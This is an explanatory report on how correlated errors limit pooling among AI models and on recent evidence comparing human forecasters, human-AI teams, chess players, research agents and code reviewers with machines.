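The pooling formula applies to machines as well as people. A million identical copies that receive the same information and make the same random choices are together only as accurate as one copy. Using models from different companies should help, as long as they make different mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a group of them gains from pooling answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate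 models, even from different companies. Pooling may therefore help less as models improve. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this effect, because two accurate models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as making the same error.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. On one dataset their majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two, the best model clearly beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made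 their errors more alike.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth four to six independent judges on the same sentences. This comparison is rough because the annotators' majority opinion was also the answer key, so a mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct, making their errors look more independent than they are. But the nine models did no better on a separate test with fixed answers, where they were worth two judges.

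*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more successful panel, which labelled products for online shops. It combined 21 judges, made by giving several models different instructions. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions.

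The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors.

| Group | Correlation | Worth in independent judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models judging sentences | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 | 2.6–3.0 |
| 10 people judging the same sentences | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 | 6–12 |
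| 21 AI judges labelling products | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The correlations for people are worked out backwards from Kohli's estimates. Spiro also cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, giving a limit of roughly three to ten judges. That makes 0.2 a reasonable assumption for people, but the comparison with 0.77 is probably unfair to the models. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7, which raises the correlation even though neither made a mistake.

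Designers can make machines' errors more independent by giving them different information. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three copies of one model forecast 375 events from a fixed set of documents. When every copy read the same documents, discussion mostly reinforced their shared mistakes. They then gave half of the documents to all three copies and divided the other half among them. The copies exchanged their reasons as well as their forecasts. Forecasting error, by the usual measure, was 12% to 18% lower than with the best rival methods. Under simple assumptions, dividing the evidence this way lowers the correlation between the copies' errors from 1 to 0.5, which makes three copies worth 1.5 independent judges instead of 1.

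### When adding agents helps

Most AI agents search websites, write software and carry out plans, so a team's success depends on how well its members divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The agents in a team worked separately, followed a coordinator, debated with one another, or both followed a coordinator and debated. Each team could use about as much computation in total as a single agent, so it couldn't win just by doing more work.

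The table shows how much the best and worst kinds of team changed the success rate on five of the six tests, relative to a single agent.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for company news. With a coordinator, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. It spent much of its budget on messages about work that needed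 no discussion.

Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that better models will still benefit from teamwork, but on harder tasks than today's models do. Checking also helped limit the spread of mistakes. By one measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17-fold, while those with a coordinator amplified them about fourfold. The difference in finished tasks was much smaller, since even the separate teams failed only modestly more often than a single agent.

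The fixed budget makes this a fair test of how to organise a given amount of computing, but a company that wants to solve a valuable problem can buy more computing. The experiment therefore understates what machine groups can gain from size, and it doesn't show how thousands of agents would perform. Some of the software tests used only 20 tasks for each configuration, so small differences in those results are weak evidence.

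### Who gains more, and on which tasks

People probably gain more from size than machines do when a group has to average judgments that nobody can check, because people's errors are less alike. If the correlation between errors were 0.2 for people and 0.4 for machines, the average of a very large group would have a typical error 45% as large as an individual's for people and 63% as large for machines. But the machines might start with smaller errors. If a person is typically wrong by 10 kilograms and a machine by 6, the human crowd will be off by about 4.5 kilograms and the machine crowd by about 3.8. At these correlations, the human crowd is more accurate only if a single machine's typical error is more than about 71% of a single person's.

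Groups of machines should gain more from size than groups of people on problems with checkable answers, such as proving a theorem or finding a fault in a program. A company can run more copies by buying computing power, and only one copy has to succeed, though blind spots shared by all the copies would still leave some problems unsolved. Machines should also gain more on large jobs that divide neatly, since they can copy skills and pass on information faster than people can. But human organisations have coordinated thousands of members for centuries, while the controlled evidence for machines comes from small teams. Neither people nor machines gain much from size on tasks where each step has to wait for the one before.

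The human advantage in averaging may last longest where people know different things, rather than just think differently. A nurse notices that a patient has stopped finishing meals, and a farmer knows which field floods first. Eight billion people collect a lot of information like this, and much of it never reaches any training data. Machines can get some of it with sensors or by asking, and the experiment by Li, Tao and colleagues suggests that they would use it well. The more they got, the less reason there would be to expect a large human group to outperform them.

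## Whether human forecasting groups still match machines

Forecasting is a good test of whether pooled human judgment can still compete with machines. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, so groups have a reason to average their opinions, and everyone can be scored objectively once the outcome is known. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet.

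For years the standard to beat has been the pooled judgment of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, the score is

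(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe.

Luck has a large effect on any single score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 on such events, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. But on any one of these events, the better forecaster will score either 0.09 or 0.49. Detecting a small difference in skill therefore takes many questions, and some of the contests in 2026 had fewer than a hundred.

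### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly sets new yes-or-no questions for AI systems. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, for example whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A computer program generates the other half, called "dataset questions", from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

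In July 2026, soon after Astral Codex Ten published the blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Forecasting Research Institute published its own answer, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from the start-up Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it, since too little data could also produce a high p-value. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

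The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. It also noted that the margins of error overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) suggests that the comparison between human and AI forecasters is less reliable than it looks. The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and the AI systems answered different questions. The published scores can also mislead. On ForecastBench's 100-point scale, where higher is better, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.

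Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected that a single set of human forecasts from 2024 doesn't show how superforecasters would compete now. It added in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. It also cited controlled trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The criticism is fair, though the company has a commercial interest in making it. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment expects the results to go out of date in the same way unless the design changes.

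### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval in which people and machines answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026. AI bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

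Metaculus pooled the professionals' forecasts and compared them with those of ten bots, chosen for their results on the other questions. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −1.25, which is what they would get for giving an event a 79% chance when the professionals gave it 80%. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for the following season.

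| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast when professionals say 80% | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% | No |

The professionals won both 2026 seasons, but by margins that luck could easily explain (p = 0.247 in spring and 0.935 in summer). Ranked individually, they would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including that season's top four.

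People did worse in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants. An AI system won it for the first time, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. However, the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which suits a machine that can recheck every question day and night. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author wrote a year earlier that machines couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

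### Who is competing with whom

The word "parity" covers several different comparisons.

| Contest | Human side | Machine side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Median of superforecasters' answers from 2024 | Single systems, which may use search and several models | No clear difference |
| FutureEval, spring and summer 2026 | Ten professionals who could confer | Ten leading bots, pooled | Professionals ahead, within the range of luck |
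| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Individuals of varying skill | Individual AI systems | AI first, second and fifth |

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, argued that comparing one model with a crowd's median was unfair to the model, because a median is usually more accurate than the typical person in the crowd. Good Judgment thinks ForecastBench is unfair to people because it leaves out teamwork. Both can be right, since the median of 39 people working alone is more accurate than most individuals and probably less accurate than a good team.

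FutureEval is the fairest of the three contests because it compares a human team against a machine team on the same new questions. It is also the one where people do best. But top forecasters already use AI for research, so even there the human side isn't purely human. Whether they improve on the AI's own forecasts is a separate question.

Machine forecasters vary just as much. The best systems add search, private data and several rounds of checking to an ordinary model. Their lead over ordinary models may be temporary, since Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2026 that it was only about six months.

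### Whether machines beat the market price

A prediction market is also a human collective. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely they think it is. ForecastBench gives its forecasters this price, or a forecasting website's equivalent, as it stood ten days before their answers are due. A machine could therefore get a respectable score by copying a human crowd. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

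Dominus calculated how much seeing the market price improves forecasts, using the basic models that ForecastBench runs both with and without it. Without the price, these models typically score 51.5 on market questions, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With it they typically score 68.1, which is still below the 70.9 they would get by copying the price unchanged. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

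Dominus then tested 527 entrants against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Before that correction, two entrants looked significantly better than the market, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Luck alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entrants that were plausibly no better or worse than the market.

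The best AI system and the best human group deserve more credit than that calculation gives them. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to test each separately, and both then beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017). The test was also harder than Dominus suggests. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that entrants saw, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate. Both may therefore have added a little to the market's judgment, but very few other entrants did.

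Machines can also forecast about as well as a prediction market without seeing its prices. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, blocked known prediction-market sites and let eight models search for information published before 1 July 2026. On 54 questions that Polymarket had also priced, six of the models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without search, all eight scored below it. The events had already happened when the models were tested, so a few later facts may have got through the filter. Fifty-four questions are also too few to rank the models against the market with confidence.

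The models' weaknesses were clearer over the full set of 287 questions. On 76 of them, the models' average score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, with or without search. In one case, the models followed published predictions they had found through search, all of which overestimated a film's opening weekend.

Good Judgment argues that its superforecasters can see when a market is wrong. It describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, so this one success is weak evidence of skill. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which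 would be better evidence.

Some AI forecasters have made money by betting against the market. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case picked from a very large number of traders. The company FutureSearch had a more modest return, with its $100,000 portfolio growing by 6% between June and September 2026.

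Market prices are also becoming less useful as a measure of human judgment. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these markets. If he is right, future contests between AI and the market will mostly be between machines.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Decision-makers often want answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if the central bank raises interest rates. Astral Codex Ten reports, from conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them in about late 2025. A year later, the institute's experts thought machines were still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. Cassi disagrees. The company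 is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but a firm's confidence in its own product is weak evidence.

Causal questions are harder still. Suppose cities tend to cut their police budgets after crime has fallen. A forecaster could correctly predict that crime will be low in cities that make cuts, without knowing whether the cuts affect crime. Nobody can rerun a city's history to find out. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This should show whether machines can tell causes from correlations in the game, but the results may not hold in the real world.

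Long-range AI forecasts remain almost untested. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes human judgment still has an edge in forecasts that span years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check. A somewhat longer live test will begin in early 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to compete with people on about 35 questions that will resolve by the end of that year.

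Human and AI forecasters have both done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI. Because progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others, these forecasts may all reflect one large mistake.

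Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that no benchmark tests how well forecasters decide which questions to ask. A government might get an excellent forecast of next year's wheat price and still be surprised by a fertiliser shortage that nobody had asked about.

### Small teams and large crowds

The strongest human results in these contests come from small groups of carefully chosen people. Metaculus's ten professionals have a better record than the pooled forecasts of all the site's users. Bots show the same pattern. In summer 2026, the ten leading bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Forecasters differ in skill, so adding more of them can make a simple median worse. This weakens the hope that people can keep up with machines through numbers alone.

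Better ways of connecting people might still change this. The professionals could talk to one another, but none of these contests included a large group organised the way Louis Rosenberg proposes. His basketball swarms didn't compete against a current AI system either. A conversational swarm of superforecasters might beat both the professionals and the bots, and Metaculus could test this by entering one in a future season.

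Close results in forecasting are also poor evidence that people could keep up elsewhere. Chance limits how well anyone can predict, and even a superintelligence could not predict a fair coin toss better than a child. If people and machines are both near that limit on some questions, they will get similar scores even if their abilities differ greatly. Chance does not limit mathematical proof in this way, so a more capable machine can get much further ahead there. Human groups may therefore stay competitive at forecasting for some time after they fall behind at other intellectual work.

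Human forecasting groups may find it harder to stay in business. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If both were equally accurate, few people would routinely pay for the human forecast, though a client might still buy one as a second opinion on a major decision.

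## Whether people add anything to a stronger machine

A client who buys a human forecast as a second opinion has to decide how much weight to give it. If the machine is usually more accurate, adding the human forecast might improve the final forecast, change nothing or make it worse. The outcome depends on how large the person's errors are, how closely they resemble the machine's, and how the client combines the two forecasts.

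### The rule for combining judgments

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the cost of repairing a bridge, in millions of pounds. Neither is too high or too low on average, but the person's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the machine's have a standard deviation of 1. The client gives the person's estimate a weight of w and the machine's a weight of 1 − w. If the correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the combined estimate's error is

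4w² + (1 − w)² + 4rw(1 − w)

Suppose the machine's estimate has an error variance of 1 and the person's has an error variance of 4. If their errors are independent (r = 0), the best weight on the person's estimate is 0.2, which lowers the combined variance to 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. A simple average of the two estimates has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is worse than the machine alone. Whether the person improves the result in this example therefore depends on how much weight their estimate gets.

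If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the person is zero. In general, with standard deviations σₚ for the person and σₘ for the machine,

best weight on the person = (σₘ² − rσₚσₘ) / (σₚ² + σₘ² − 2rσₚσₘ)

The best weight on the person's answer is positive only when r, the correlation between the two errors, is less than σₘ/σₚ, the ratio of the machine's standard deviation to the person's. Averaging in a weaker judge's answer therefore helps only below that ratio. Above it, the best weight is negative, which means moving the estimate away from the person's answer. That can work in theory, because the person's answer gives a clue to an error that both share, but it would be an odd way to use advice.

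In the table, the person's standard deviation stays at 2 while the machine's shrinks. When their errors are independent, the best weight to give the person equals the percentage by which the error variance falls, so one column shows both.

| Machine's standard deviation | Person helps if the correlation is below | Best weight on an independent person, and fall in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
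| 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% |

The first row is encouraging for human forecasting teams, which were still about as accurate as the best machines in 2026. When two forecasters are equally accurate, combining their forecasts helps unless they make exactly the same errors. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the machine improves. If a person's errors had a correlation of 0.2 with the machine's, the person would stop helping once the machine's typical error fell to a fifth of the person's.

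This rule applies the same weight to every case. A radiologist who knows which scans the software tends to get wrong could overrule it on those and defer to it on the rest, which might work better than any fixed weight. Experiments are needed to test whether people can do this.

### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. This gave 370 comparisons, expressed in standard deviations of performance (Hedges' g).

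On average, the human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the teams did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

The combination rule doesn't predict such losses, because a team can match a better machine by giving the person's judgment no weight. The losses therefore show that the teams combined their judgments badly, and the people may still have known something useful. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

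They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would have been correct on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird-watchers came fairly close to that 95%. The people judging reviews could have scored up to 15 points higher than the AI by overruling it only when it was wrong, but they scored four points lower.

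The results also varied by task. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on average when choosing among fixed options. They gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, but this gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could have been luck. In most of the experiments, the person and the machine both made the whole decision, and only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. People may add more when they do a part that suits them than when they second-guess a machine's finished answer.

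The AI in these experiments was mostly older software that did not generate text or images. In October 2026 the same three researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI in which AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. It covers 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
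| Team compared with the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the second figure | 370 | 171 |

Better AI has not removed the problem, at least in the published experiments. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support to Weston and Foerster's hope that their skills are complementary. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Removing outliers reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

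Both analyses set a demanding standard, because they identify the better party after the results are known. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its doctors or its software are more accurate might reasonably use both. Once it knows the software is better, these results suggest that letting doctors freely overrule the software is usually a mistake.

### Thirty crowdfunding ventures

A business forecasting contest run from the University of Michigan shows how combining people with a machine can go wrong even when the people aren't overconfident. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models judged every pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. All 30 projects launched after the models had finished training.

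The human participants were 346 managers, whose answers the researchers pooled into one ranking, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30 projects without using technology. The projects eventually raised between $10 and $481,926.

| Forecaster | Correlation with actual ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured by its top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
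| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The preprint elsewhere puts the best investor at roughly 60% of pairs, but 67% fits the correlation better.

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the 0.74 that Gemini achieved alone. The published correlations explain why. The investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.50 with Gemini's, so if the ranks are treated as ordinary scores, an equal mixture should achieve

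(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 × (1 + 0.50)) ≈ 0.69

which is close to the actual result. The best possible mixture would have given the investor a weight of about 13% and raised the correlation only from 0.740 to 0.746. In this contest, then, nearly everything useful in the investor's ranking was already in the machine's. Adding a second strong model, GPT-5 Mini, raised the correlation to 0.77, though a gain that small could have been luck.

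The managers' result is more favourable to people. They were hardly better than chance at ordering typical pairs of projects, but their five favourites included most of the biggest successes, while the best investor's did not. Someone looking for a few outstanding projects might still learn something from a crowd. But with only 30 projects, one or two large successes could account for most of that 85%.

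Csaszar and colleagues combined finished rankings, so their study doesn't show what an investor could have achieved by discussing the projects with Gemini. Three investors are also a small sample of human expertise. The result still contrasts with *The Role of Soft Information in Crowdfunding*, an older study that found human ratings of live Kickstarter campaigns more accurate than predictions from software alone. That study attributed people's advantage to "soft" cues that the software could not process. Language models can read a project's description as well as its numbers, so they have probably removed part of that advantage.

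### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that eventually surpassed them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess" against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier, but the assisted match ended 3–3. The computers helped both players avoid tactical errors, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

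The best-known success for such teams came in a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov later argued that a good method of working with the machine had mattered more than strength at chess. Human-computer teams also outplayed programs that competed alone. Chess programs at the time calculated tactics very well but often misjudged long-term plans, so a competent person made different mistakes and could correct some of the program's.

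Since then the programs have improved enormously, and any remaining human contribution should be easiest to find in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Before there were strong programs, the best players won by large margins. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the world correspondence title in 2022, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards himself won a North American tournament with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996.

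Draws are now the normal result in correspondence chess. In Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws*, an online discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, one participant blames the players' programs for an exceptionally high draw rate. Another says an experimental tournament makes players start from set openings because every game would otherwise be a draw. These comments are informal and give no figures, but tournament results support them. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, a seven-player correspondence final played from August 2022 to June 2026 needed an extra tie-break, which favoured the lower-rated player.

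People may still be improving a program's moves even when most games end in draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that even human champions draw far more often than they did in the 19th century, because they make fewer mistakes. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so if a program plays well enough to draw alone, a person's improvements to its moves won't change the result. A proper test would match human-computer teams against the same program running alone on equally powerful computers, preferably from unbalanced openings. Without that test, there is no good evidence that people still add measurable strength, and any contribution they make is too small to win many games.

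Edwards calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine for other fields. The comparison is fair for tasks with fixed rules and a clear result, but in most work someone also has to decide what counts as success.

### Research and programming

AI companies have begun to measure how often their own research agents need help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour and were succeeding more often. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

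This is good evidence that people were still closely involved, though it doesn't show how much they added. An agent might have finished some of the tasks without the intervention. A researcher might also have stepped in to correct a mistake, supply a fact the agent couldn't find, or explain what she had wanted. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose result was unclear.

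The company says that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. But agents now provide some of the help that colleagues used to give one another. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them.

An independent test suggests why people still do the planning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

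The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the failures were errors of judgment. Both agents began with sensible ideas similar to the authors' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, unconvincing tests. AI reviewers repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough and identified many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

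People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. None of this supplied the judgment the agents lacked, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a human partner would have improved the papers. An experienced researcher might have made a large difference by telling the agents on the second day to go back to their first idea, and a future experiment could easily test that.

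The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released stronger models, so this result from mid-2026 may already be out of date.

### Human review of AI-written code

When machines produce most of the work, people often move from doing it to checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

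The company approached its goal in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo or repair did not rise.

One explanation is that human reviewers added little that software couldn't. Another is that they caught problems that take more than a few months to appear, such as code that works but is hard to change. Reviewing also teaches engineers how the system works, and a count of faulty changes doesn't measure the loss of that knowledge. The company did not assign AI use at random, and other companies may see different results because this one was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

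He and colleagues also found that output rose mostly in newer parts of the code and barely in old ones. They do not establish why, but old software often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. If that explains the difference, the engineers who remember those decisions still supply knowledge that the agents lack.

### Which contributions the obsolescence test would count

The obsolescence test compares how well a machine performs alone with how well it performs when working with people. It therefore leaves out the ways people contribute to a project without improving performance.

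| What a person supplies | Example | Whether the test counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | An engineer finds a better design for a bridge | Yes |
| Private knowledge | A resident knows that one bank floods every spring | Yes, while the machine lacks the information |
| Checks | An inspector corrects a faulty calculation | Yes, if the corrections outweigh any new errors |
| Goals | A town decides that it wants a footbridge | No, unless the machine had misunderstood the task |
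| Responsibility | An engineer answers for the design in court | No |

Private knowledge can be valuable even if its owner is a poor judge of everything else. The resident may know nothing about engineering and still know something that could change the whole design. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that once good AI forecasts are widely available, companies will compete through their own data, how they frame problems and how quickly they act. A company's data is also private knowledge, but the company may not need many people to keep it.

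As a machine improves, human checks have to be more accurate to be useful. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in 1% of its designs, and an inspector corrects half of those but spoils 1% of the sound ones. In 1,000 designs, she fixes five and spoils about ten. To do more good than harm, she has to spoil fewer than about one in 200 sound designs. If the machine's error rate fell to 0.1%, the limit would be about one in 2,000. An inspector who can only ask for a second look does less damage, because her false alarms delay sound designs rather than spoil them. This is a reason to give inspectors more freedom to question a strong machine's decisions than to overrule them.

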